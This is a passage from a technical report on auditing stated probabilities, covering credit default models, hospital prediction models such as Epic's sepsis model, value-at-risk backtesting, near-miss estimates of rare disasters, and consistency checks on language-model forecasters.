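For 100 borrowers without a default, this gives 0.98%, between the 50% and 75% confidence bounds. A slightly more cautious prior gives (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1), or 0.99%. But the prior in the ECB's Jeffreys test gives 0.50%, so the auditor still has to make an arbitrary choice, now of a prior instead of a confidence level.

The choice of prior matters more when defaults are correlated. For one default among 1,000 borrowers, Tasche's estimate with the uniform prior is 0.20% if defaults are independent and 1.70% if the asset correlation is 18%. With that correlation, a single year provides so little evidence that the estimate depends heavily on the prior, which treats a PD of 50% as being as likely as one of 1%. Ruling out PDs above 10%, as Tasche suggests, lowers the estimate only to 1.61%, while ruling out those above 1% lowers it to 0.47%. Experts can supply a more realistic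 prior, but the result then depends partly on their judgment. For an audit, centering the prior on the advisor's stated PD, as with the gamma prior described earlier, makes more sense because the audit tests that number.

### Machine-learning models and language models

Logistic regression is still the industry standard for estimating probabilities of default (PDs), according to *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026). It is simple and easy for banks to justify to regulators. The binomial and Jeffreys tests need only the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so they apply equally well to more complicated models. If a model gives every borrower a different PD, the ECB has the bank sort the PDs into grades and test each grade's average. An auditor should fix the grade boundaries before the outcomes are known.

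A machine-learning model is more likely to need the test, because its developers may have trained it to rank borrowers well even if that made its probabilities less accurate. The credit model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) had a calibration error of 0.117, more than twice its developers' limit of 0.05. It was overconfident at stated risks below about 30%, where most applications fall. The paper attributes this partly to focal loss, a training method that improves the ranking of rare cases but distorts the probabilities.

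Developers can correct some calibration errors by adjusting the model's probabilities before anyone uses them. The system in *CredWise* (2026) does this with a fitted curve. The log should contain the probability before and after this correction, so that the auditor can tell whether an error comes from the model or the correction. CredWise also labels every borrower with a default probability below 15% "low risk". Borrowers in a bank's 1% and 10% grades would get the same label, so an auditor who has only the labels can't test either grade.

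Some newer models, called tabular foundation models, train on large collections of mostly artificial tables instead of the bank's loans. For each prediction, they use a table of the bank's past borrowers and their outcomes as input. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 default datasets. Two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results, and their advantage was largest when there were few borrowers or few defaults. Banks may therefore find these models most attractive for portfolios with few borrowers or defaults, which are also the hardest to audit.

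The table of past borrowers is in effect part of such a model. Adding last year's defaults to it can change the PDs without changing the model's version number, so the bank also has to log which version of the table was used. The same applies to a language model that receives examples in its prompt. In the simulated credit memos of Dai and colleagues, giving Jev, a model built for decisions, more past cases improved its default probabilities. They also found that a common measure of calibration within subgroups shows some error even when the probabilities are exactly correct, so an auditor who uses it needs to know how much error to expect by chance.

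An auditor of a language model first needs to check which event its probability describes. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) asked three open models for the probability that a borrower would repay a loan in full. Subtracting that from 100% gives the risk of default over the life of the loan, not over one year. A borrower with a 2% risk each year has a 5.9% risk over three years, so an auditor who mistook the three-year figure for a one-year figure would think the model had overstated the risk nearly threefold.

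The errors may also be much larger than those the bank tests are usually used to detect. A gap of around 20 percentage points, like those Ren and colleagues found in two older language models, would be obvious in a 1% grade within a year, even after allowing for correlation.

Forecasts of default rates averaged over an economic cycle are harder to audit. In its guide to internal models, the ECB expects banks to test machine-learning models on borrowers and periods outside the training data, according to the consultancy Management Solutions. A bank can refit a logistic regression on loans made before 2007 and test it on the crisis that followed. But a language model's training data probably includes accounts of that crisis, and the vendor will probably replace the model before another recession allows a clean test.

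| Test | Does it carry over? | What the auditor has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial and Jeffreys tests | Yes, for any stated one-year probability | Grade boundaries fixed in advance, and the probability before overrides and margins |
| One-factor limits | Yes, because the correlation comes from the economy | A lower correlation if the advisor claims to forecast the coming year |
| Comparison with the long-run default rate | Only if the model can be tested on past years without knowing the outcomes | For a language model, many years of live forecasts |
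| Upper bounds for portfolios with few defaults | Yes, if the advisor ranks the grades correctly | A check that repeated runs put borrowers in the same grades |
| The ECB's check on how many borrowers change grade in a year | Partly | A rerun of old files, to separate changes in the borrowers from changes in the model |

Until those years of forecasts exist, a bank that needs a cycle average can take the overall level from its own records. If a language model's PDs average 3% and the bank's long-run default rate for similar borrowers is 1%, the bank can divide each PD by three. The bank then relies on the model only for the differences between borrowers. The auditor can test those differences within a single year using Xu's method for mortgages, but this needs more defaults than many portfolios produce.

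## Auditing advice on clinical outcomes

A hospital often learns within days whether a prediction came true, while a lender may wait years. But hospital staff may find it harder to agree on what happened. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has several official definitions, and switching between them can change an audit's result more than a serious fault in the model would.

### Choosing the outcome and the moment of prediction

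The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical software company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran its second version at nine American hospitals without showing doctors the scores, then applied three definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits. The last column works out the observed-to-expected ratio for a model that is perfectly calibrated on the first definition:

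| Definition | Main use | Cases | Rate | AUROC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health statistics | 3,881 | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.41 |

An auditor using SEP-1 would conclude that this model overstated the risk by a factor of about 2.5, even though its AUROC is highest on that definition. The hospital should either use the definition the vendor trained the model on or recalibrate the model to the definition its doctors care about.

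Alerts can also create the recorded outcome, because a patient counts as a Sepsis-3 case only if a doctor orders a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt both. Running the model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did, avoids this problem and keeps the advice from changing the treatment.

The auditor then has to choose which score to test. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many studies use each patient's highest score. That makes a calibrated model seem to overestimate risk. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 2% risk of sepsis on arrival, and by evening the risk has risen to 4% for half of them and fallen to zero for the rest. All these estimates are correct, and 20 patients will develop sepsis, but adding up each patient's highest estimate predicts 30 cases. It's better to take one score per patient at a fixed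 moment, such as two hours after arrival, and count the events in a fixed period afterwards.

### A worked audit

Here is a year of invented results for a model that predicts death within 30 days of surgery. The hospital ran it silently on 10,000 patients and plans to give extra monitoring to anyone with a predicted risk above 2%.

| Stated risk | Patients | Average stated risk | Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Ratio (95% interval) |
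|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | 6,000 | 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 1.67 (0.80 to 3.07) |
| 0.2% to 0.6% | 2,500 | 0.4% | 10 | 13 | 1.30 (0.69 to 2.22) |
| 0.6% to 2% | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 10 | 1.00 (0.48 to 1.84) |
| 2% to 5% | 400 | 3% | 12 | 9 | 0.75 (0.34 to 1.41) |
| Above 5% | 100 | 12% | 12 | 7 | 0.58 (0.24 to 1.16) |
| All | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 49 | 0.98 (0.73 to 1.30) |

The model is about right on average, and every interval in the table includes 1. But the ratio falls steadily from the lowest-risk group to the highest-risk group. The calibration slope, which reflects that trend, is 0.77 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.95), so the stated risks are too extreme.

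The fitted line also gives a smooth calibration curve:

true log-odds = −1.07 + 0.77 × stated log-odds

A stated risk of 0.1% corresponds to an estimated outcome rate of about 0.17% (95% interval 0.11% to 0.28%), 2% to about 1.7% (1.2% to 2.4%), and 12% to about 7% (4% to 12%). The auditor should plot the curve on logarithmic axes, because linear axes would crowd 95% of the patients into the bottom corner.

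Analysts often prefer a more flexible curve, which estimates the death rate at each stated risk mainly from patients with similar stated risks. Its uncertainty band comes from bootstrapping the patients. The curve can reveal a bend that the straight line misses, but with only 49 deaths, its shape would mostly reflect chance. The straight line is steadier because it uses all the deaths to estimate each point, though its intervals are too narrow if the true relationship bends.

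The monitoring decision depends on the risks near 2%. Between 0.6% and 5%, 19 deaths occurred and the model predicted 22, a ratio of 0.86 (0.52 to 1.35). If the hospital accepts true risks up to 1.5 times the stated risk, the model passes in this range by both this count and the fitted line. It may send some patients to extra monitoring unnecessarily, because patients with a true risk of 2% have a stated risk of about 2.5%. The hospital could reasonably use the model to assign monitoring, but surgeons shouldn't quote its lowest risks to patients who are deciding whether to have an operation.

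### How calibration decays

A model that passes this year may fail later. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of US veterans' hospitals by Davis and colleagues. They used several methods to build models of kidney injury from patients admitted in 2003, then tested the models on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overstated the risk. Over that period, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, while patients got older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which compares seven methods on veterans' admissions, reports that random forests and neural networks lost less calibration than regressions did.

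EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues cite results for 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland:

| | Average stated risk | Observed death rate | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period, 2001 | 5.6% | 4.1% | 0.73 |
| End of the period, 2011 | 7.6% | 2.8% | 0.37 |

Surgeons were operating on older patients, so the predicted risk rose, while deaths became less common. The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so a hospital tracking only the AUROC would not have noticed the problem.

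When only the overall level has drifted, the hospital can correct the model simply by adding the same amount to every patient's log-odds, which for rare events is close to multiplying every stated risk by the observed-to-expected ratio. If the importance of individual risk factors has changed, the hospital may have to refit the model. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive care in the Polish region of Silesia from 2010 to 2020, found that many factors had changed in importance. But the changes partly canceled out, and on later patients the calibration slope stayed near 1 while the overall level moved.

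Adjusting the level is also safer when events are rare, because the hospital estimates only one number. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that adjusting the level was more reliable than refitting when recent outcomes were few and the slope was stable. They also found that routine updates could make the predictions less stable.

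Frequent retraining makes more sense for common events. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* compares a model retrained every week with one never retrained. The calibration intercept, which should be zero, was 0.034 with retraining and 0.321 without. If the slope is 1, an intercept of 0.321 means the true odds were 38% higher than the model predicted. The difference was much less visible in the Brier score, which was 0.113 with retraining and 0.123 without. But weekly retraining produces 52 model versions a year, so an auditor of rare outcomes would have to pool their results.

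### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known outside test of a hospital AI model is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which examined the first version of Epic's model when hundreds of American hospitals were using it. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, and 2,552 of them involved sepsis.

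The model's AUROC was 0.63, and its calibration was poor. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time, so it added little to what doctors already knew.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the gap between those figures and the Michigan researchers' lower result came from how each analysis defined sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after doctors had begun to act. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong,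 but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

Epic released the second version in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own patients, and it predicts Sepsis-3 instead of billing codes. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 visits at four health systems. To compare the sites, the researchers used the threshold score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

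| Health system | AUROC, version 2 | Threshold score | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. The comparison left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the new version isn't reliable for them. At Michigan, that excluded 30% of sepsis cases.

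The new version ranks patients better, but Dutta and colleagues describe its calibration as relatively poor. Under Sepsis-3, its average calibration error was 5 percentage points, when only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. A model that gave every patient a 2.9% risk would have had no calibration error. Part of this error arises because the scores aren't meant as percentages, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. A hospital that wants probabilities has to convert the scores using its own patients' outcomes, and the thresholds in the table suggest that one hospital's conversion won't work at another.

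As of August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version and that more than 100 still used the old one.

### Finding small groups with wrong predictions

A model's risk estimates can be accurate on average across a hospital but badly wrong for a few hundred patients. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 surgical patients take a blood thinner, and the model estimates their risk of death at 0.5% when it is actually 1.5%. The hospital should then expect 4.5 deaths among them rather than the 1.5 the model predicts. The three extra deaths would raise the overall ratio by only 0.06.

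Even an auditor who checks this group has only a 47% chance of detecting the tripled risk with a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the auditor also tests 19 other groups and divides the 5% among all 20, the chance drops to 17%. Combining traits to define groups, such as older women on blood thinners, quickly produces more groups than anyone could test.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, avoid naming the groups in advance. Their test asks whether the model is wrong by more than a chosen tolerance for any group of patients. To look for understated risks, the auditor does the following:

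1. Split the patients into two parts. On one part, train several machine-learning models to predict where the advisor's stated risk plus the tolerance is still too low.
2. Use each of these models to sort the remaining patients, from the largest predicted error to the smallest.
3. Go down each list, adding up the actual errors and giving more weight to patients with larger predicted errors. An actual error here is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the stated risk plus tolerance. Record the highest total that any list reaches.
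4. Simulate outcomes as if every patient's true risk equaled the stated risk plus the tolerance. Repeat this many times and calculate the highest total each time.
5. Reject the advisor if the real total exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

If the advisor is wrong mainly for one group, those patients should cluster near the top of a list, and the total will climb and then fall. The peak's position indicates the group's size. To find out who is in the group, the auditor shuffles one patient characteristic at a time and sees which shuffle lowers the peak most. Because the simulation repeats the whole search through the lists, searching many groups doesn't raise the false-alarm rate above 5%. A version that uses cross-validation makes better use of the data, but guarantees that rate only for large samples.

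Feng and colleagues tried the method at a San Francisco hospital, on a model that predicts death within a year. They trained the model on 250,000 patients and audited it on samples of 4,000 to 8,000, with a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points. The test's detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. Using the test, they found that the model underestimated risk for patients under 60 with predicted risks above 40%.

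Deaths were common in that group. For rare events, a tolerance of 2.5 points is far too wide, since a patient with a stated risk of 0.5% could have a true risk of 3%, six times as high, without counting as an error. The auditor can use a proportional tolerance instead, such as 1.5 times the stated risk, and the simulation still works. But the method also has to learn which patients' risks are misstated. Splitting the surgical data in half leaves about 25 deaths for training, and only about two of those would be among the patients on blood thinners, too few for any algorithm to find the group reliably. In Feng and colleagues' main simulations, the affected group always made up at least a quarter of all cases.

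When outcomes are rare, the auditor will usually do better to choose a few patient groups in advance on medical grounds and collect data on more deaths from other hospitals.

### Pooling hospitals

Adding hospitals provides more events, but a model's calibration can differ greatly between them. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average observed-to-expected ratio was 0.65, and the 95% prediction interval for a new group ran from 0.23 to 1.89. The average is therefore a poor guide to whether the model would overstate or understate the risk at the next hospital.

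Partial pooling is a compromise between treating the hospitals as identical and judging each one alone. The auditor pulls every hospital's ratio toward the average, and pulls hardest where there are fewest events. If the average ratio is 1, the auditor can use the gamma prior described earlier, which adds *a* to both the observed and the expected events before dividing them. Here the other hospitals determine *a*. If true ratios typically differ from the average by about 50%, as in the COVID-19 test, *a* is about 4. If they differ by about 10%, *a* is 100. Here are three hospitals from a large network, each with twice as many deaths as the model predicted:

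| Expected deaths | Observed deaths | Own ratio | Partially pooled, *a* = 4 | Partially pooled, *a* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.02 |
| 8 | 16 | 2.0 | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 1.93 | 1.33 |

Four deaths instead of two could easily be chance, so it makes sense to discount the difference. But if the model does fail at the small hospital, partial pooling will hide much of the error, so the auditor should publish each hospital's own counts next to the pooled estimate. Hospitals can take part without sharing patient records, since pooling needs only the two counts from each. Wong and colleagues also analyzed each site separately and combined only the results.

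Before pooling, the auditor has to check that the hospitals count the same thing. Wong and colleagues report two counts of deaths for each site, and the gap between them varies:

| Health system | Deaths in hospital | Deaths within 30 days | In-hospital deaths ÷ 30-day deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 187 | 338 | 0.55 |
| MetroHealth | 465 | 798 | 0.58 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 574 | 797 | 0.72 |
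| Emory Healthcare | 405 | 541 | 0.75 |

The last column shows the observed-to-expected ratio a model would have if it predicted 30-day deaths perfectly but the auditor counted only deaths in hospital. The model would appear to overstate the risk everywhere, and to be worse at Michigan than at Emory, even though only the follow-up differed.

A model's inputs can also vary with the clinician who records them. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumors in which the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about zero to 20% depending on the clinician. A survey found that the clinicians disagreed about the definition of hormonal therapy and that some had asked about it more thoroughly than others. A model that uses this variable will give different risks to identical patients if their clinicians record it differently.

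To separate recording differences from miscalibration, the auditor can apply one definition to every hospital's raw records and have doctors review a sample of charts without seeing the model's scores. When the outcome is rare, a simple random sample would contain almost no cases, so the sample should include many of the recorded events, as well as patients with high stated risks and no recorded event. Real differences in risk can still remain. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports dangerous aneurysms in 2.4% of children with Kawasaki disease in a group from Suzhou and 9.7% in one from Fuzhou, and corrects the resulting miscalibration by adjusting only the overall level of the predicted risks.

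### What hospitals and vendors monitor now

Few vendors promise audits like these. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues, which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment. That figure counts plans, so it doesn't show how many vendors have checked calibration. Draft FDA guidance from 2025 says manufacturers should have a monitoring plan, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. Wong and colleagues note that many hospitals adopt sepsis models without testing them on their own patients.

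Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 2025. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (May 2026) says that most monitoring in radiology consists of occasional reviews of a few hand-labeled scans. It proposes running five other models alongside a commercial model that detects brain bleeding, and warning the radiologist when the models disagree. This works without access to the commercial model's internals and warns the radiologist while they are still reading the scan. But it measures agreement, so it can't show whether bleeding is present in 90% of the scans to which the commercial model gives a 90% chance of bleeding. A hospital could check that quite quickly by having radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's answer.

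Dutta and colleagues mention newer sepsis models that use language models to extract information from doctors' and nurses' notes. A new template for nursing notes could then change the stated risks even if the patients stayed the same, so the audit log should record the template as well as the model version.

When the risk estimate comes directly from a language model, the hospital can audit it the same way as the surgical model. In the ChatGPT test described earlier, adding an instruction to reason step by step considerably lowered the estimated risks of death. A hospital that edits its prompt should therefore treat the result as a new model and start a new count of expected and observed deaths.

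## Auditing advice on market crashes and other tail risks

A bank that trades every day knows its profit or loss each evening, so an auditor can test an advisor's forecasts of bad days within a few years. Forecasts of a once-a-century crash can't be tested this way, so the auditor has to rely on indirect evidence.

### Value at risk and the traffic-light test

Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is $10 million, it should lose more than that on one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called a breach.

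Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks count breaches over 250 trading days, or about a year, and a day with missing data counts as a breach. An accurate VaR produces 2.5 breaches on average. The bank makes one count from its actual losses and another from the losses it would have had if nobody had traded since the previous evening, and the higher count applies. The second count is useful for auditing an AI advisor because traders can't make a warning look exaggerated by acting on it during the day.

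Up to 4 breaches put the bank in the green zone, 5 to 9 in amber and 10 or more in red. In amber, the multiplier that sets the bank's capital rises from 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.92. In red it rises to 2, and the supervisor may ban the model. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind these limits, assuming independent days:

| True breach rate | Green | Amber | Red |
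|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as stated | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the stated breach rate is therefore rated green about 44% of the time and almost never rated red. The committee acknowledges that no single limit would pass accurate models and fail all the inaccurate ones, so it has an amber zone. Its limits for individual trading desks are even looser. A desk loses the right to use its own model only after more than 12 breaches at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. An accurate model would have about 6 breaches at the 97.5% level.

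A modest error in a loss estimate can cause a large error in how often losses exceed it. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, considers a bank whose losses exceed its reported 1% value-at-risk (VaR) on 3% of days. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, the reported VaR is only about 20% too low. A standard test detects the error 65% of the time with one year of data and about 90% of the time with two.

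### Breaches that come together

The traffic-light test does not account for when the breaches happen. Four breaches in a row leave a bank in the green zone, although they may do more damage than eight spread over the year.

In 1998, the economist Peter Christoffersen proposed comparing the breach rate on days after a breach with the rate on other days. If a bank has four breaches in a row in the middle of the year, three of the four days that follow a breach are also breaches, compared with one of the other 245. An accurate VaR would give about 1% in both groups. This check uses only the previous day, so it would miss breaches that came every other day. The duration test in *Marginals Versus Copulas* (2021) examines the gaps between breaches. These should average 100 days, and the chance of a breach shouldn't depend on how long ago the last one was. *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions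 with application to risk management* (2017) extends the dynamic quantile test, which uses regression to test whether earlier breaches or the VaR itself predict the next breach.

Breaches often cluster. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found that large banks' VaRs were too high before the 2008 financial crisis, but that during the crisis there were too many breaches and they came in clusters. In March 2020 breaches jumped at many banks at once. Regulators used their discretion to limit the resulting rise in capital requirements, according to Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crisis*. *Evaluating Banks’ Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) reports that breaches in the previous ten business days helped predict new ones, especially during the pandemic.

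Too few breaches are also a sign of miscalibration. If their VaRs are accurate, 36 banks should have about 23 breaches a quarter between them. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, an article in the trade press, reports a combined 10 to 30 breaches a quarter at about three dozen US banks from late 2021 to early 2023, after six quarters with no more than seven. The article presents the higher counts as a sign of trouble, but the VaRs look less accurate in the earlier quarters.

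### How large the worst losses are

VaR doesn't measure how large the loss will be in a breach. Two banks can each have a VaR of $10 million and 2.5 breaches a year, while one loses $12 million on an average breach day and the other loses $40 million. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss on the days beyond the VaR. The Basel rules now use ES to set capital, but the traffic-light test still checks only VaR.

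Expected shortfall is harder to test because the auditor has to check an average over a handful of extreme days, and one huge loss can dominate it. No scoring rule gives its best expected score to the true expected shortfall when the forecaster states nothing else. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2022), in *E-backtesting*, found that most existing tests also needed a fixed sample size and assumptions about how losses behave. Their own method uses e-values, the returns on a bet against the advisor. For a stated VaR and ES at level *p*, each day's e-value is

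*e* = max(loss − VaR, 0) / ((1 − *p*) × (ES − VaR))

If the advisor is right, each dollar staked pays back $1 on average. Suppose the 99% VaR is $10 million and the ES is $14 million. Each dollar staked then pays back nothing on a day without a breach, $100 after a loss of $14 million, and $500 after a loss of $30 million. The gambler stakes a small share of the money each day, say 0.1%. Each quiet day reduces the total by 0.1%, while the $30 million loss increases it by about 50%. The gambler can change the share from day to day using past losses, and the auditor can reject the forecasts once the original dollar has grown to $20.

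Ruodu Wang, one of the method's inventors, describes a test on the NASDAQ stock index from 2005 to 2021. Within months of the 2007–2008 crisis, the test decisively rejected forecasts that assumed normally distributed shocks. Evidence also built up against forecasts with heavier tails, but more slowly. The test never rejected a forecast set 10% above the best of these.

Without a crisis, the wait can be very long. Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, simulated heavy-tailed losses, measured from the level that losses exceed one day in 20. When an advisor stated both the 99% VaR and the ES at 60% of their true size, the test needed 2,090 trading days, more than eight years, for an 80% chance of reaching the threshold of 20. When the VaR was right but the advisor stated only 40% of the gap between VaR and ES, the test needed 5,156 days for the same chance. At the 99.9% level,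 6,000 days weren't enough even when the advisor stated a fortieth of the gap, because only about six of those days have a breach. Lowering the threshold to 2.2 cuts the eight-year wait to about four years but allows a false-alarm rate of up to 45%.

An AI advisor may state the average loss in a crash without giving a value-at-risk. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) develops a version of the e-backtest for that case, but this version accumulates evidence more slowly.

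### Near misses

If an advisor puts the risk of a crash at 1% a year, the rule of three implies that an auditor would need about 300 years without a crash to rule out a higher risk. The auditor can instead look at events that could have become disasters.

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has estimated, for each serious equipment failure, the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the reactor core melt. Adding up these chances and dividing by the number of reactor-years gives an estimate of the accident rate. If 1,000 reactor-years include ten failures with a 1% chance of a meltdown and 100 with a 0.1% chance, the total is 0.2 expected meltdowns, or one per 5,000 reactor-years, even if none has happened.

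Near misses gave an early warning that official estimates of nuclear accident risk were too low. In 1975, a government study led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen put the risk of core damage at about one in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1982, analysts used near misses from 1969 to 1979 to estimate the risk at 1.7 to 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times as high. The industry disputed this and produced a much lower figure from the same events. Worldwide, the three worst accidents have destroyed five reactor cores in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one in 4,000. That is five times Rasmussen's estimate but about a seventh of the low end of the 1982 range, although the reactors differ and three of the five were at one site.

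The weak point is the extrapolation from near misses to disasters, because it relies on a model that nobody can test on outcomes. Suppose a stock market has had 32 one-day falls of more than 5% in 40 years, and the auditor wants the risk of a fall of more than 20%. If the frequency drops eightfold each time the size of the fall doubles, the bigger fall comes once in 80 years on average, but if it drops sixteenfold, the average is once in 320 years. The 32 days may come from only three or four crises, so the data may not show which rate is right. A crash that starts in an unfamiliar way, such as a cyberattack on an exchange, might have no near misses to extrapolate from.

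### Test questions with known answers

Another approach is to test the forecaster on other questions. In the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model of expert judgment, experts estimate quantities that the analyst knows and they don't, usually about ten of them, before giving estimates for the real problem. For each quantity they state a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is calibrated, 5% of the true values fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. The analyst compares these shares *pᵢ* with the actual shares *sᵢ* over *N* questions:

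2*N* × sum of *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

The calibration score is the approximate chance that a calibrated expert would get a value at least this large. If ten answers fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 across the four ranges, the score is 0.68. If they fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, the expert's ranges are much too narrow, and the score is 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are and gives the most weight to the experts with the highest results.

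Cooke and Abigail Colson tested the method on 33 professional studies by setting some of the known answers aside. Weighting experts by their scores beat a plain average in 26 of the studies, on a measure that combined calibration with precision. But the plain averages were better calibrated, so the advantage of weighting came from narrower ranges.

An auditor can learn little about how well an advisor estimates a 0.1% risk from ten questions about 5th and 95th percentiles. A language model can answer thousands of questions, which no panel of experts would do, so an auditor could ask it for the chance that each of 10,000 listed companies will lose half its value next week. If the answers average 0.1%, the auditor should expect 10 such falls, although a bad week for the market could produce many more. The outcomes can't be in the model's training data because they haven't happened yet. But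 a model that estimates this risk well for individual companies could still be bad at estimating the risk of a market crash.

### Probabilities that contradict each other

An auditor can also check whether an advisor's probabilities are consistent. Suppose the advisor puts the risk of a crash at 2% in each of the next ten years, and the risk of at least one crash in the decade at 30%. The ten-year figure can't exceed the sum of the yearly ones, 20%, so at least one number is wrong. Somebody who could bet at these odds would make a certain profit:

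| Bet | If no crash | If one crash | If two crash years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy ten one-year bets, each costing 2 cents and paying $1 | −$0.20 | +$0.80 | +$1.80 |
| Sell one ten-year bet for 30 cents, paying $1 | +$0.30 | −$0.70 | −$0.70 |
| Total | **+$0.10** | **+$0.10** | **+$1.10** |

A ten-year figure of 10% would be harder to judge. If the years were independent, the figure would be 18.3%, but 10% is possible if crash years tend to cluster in the same decades. For a stricter test, the auditor can ask for each year's risk given that no crash has happened yet. If that risk is always 2%, the ten-year figure must be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%, whether or not crashes cluster.

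*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested language models with ten checks of this kind. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the simplest check, which compares the probability of an event with the probability that it won't happen, more than half the time. Models with more consistent answers generally had better Brier scores. The correlation was strongest for a check on conditional probabilities, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the simplest check, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

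The pass mark in that experiment is too lenient for rare events. Suppose an advisor gives a crash a 0.1% chance and "no crash" a 99% chance. The second answer implies a 1% chance of a crash, ten times the first, yet the advisor passes because its violation score under the published formula is 0.005 and a failure starts at 0.01. An auditor of tail risks should compare the two implied risks as a ratio.

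*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models on next-day stock returns and measured their inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee per dollar staked. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B assigned probabilities of 40% and 38.3% to two separate ranges of returns, but 81.7% to the two combined, instead of 78.3%. It was still the most consistent model. The gambler's guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar against it and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The ranking by consistency closely matched the ranking by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91.

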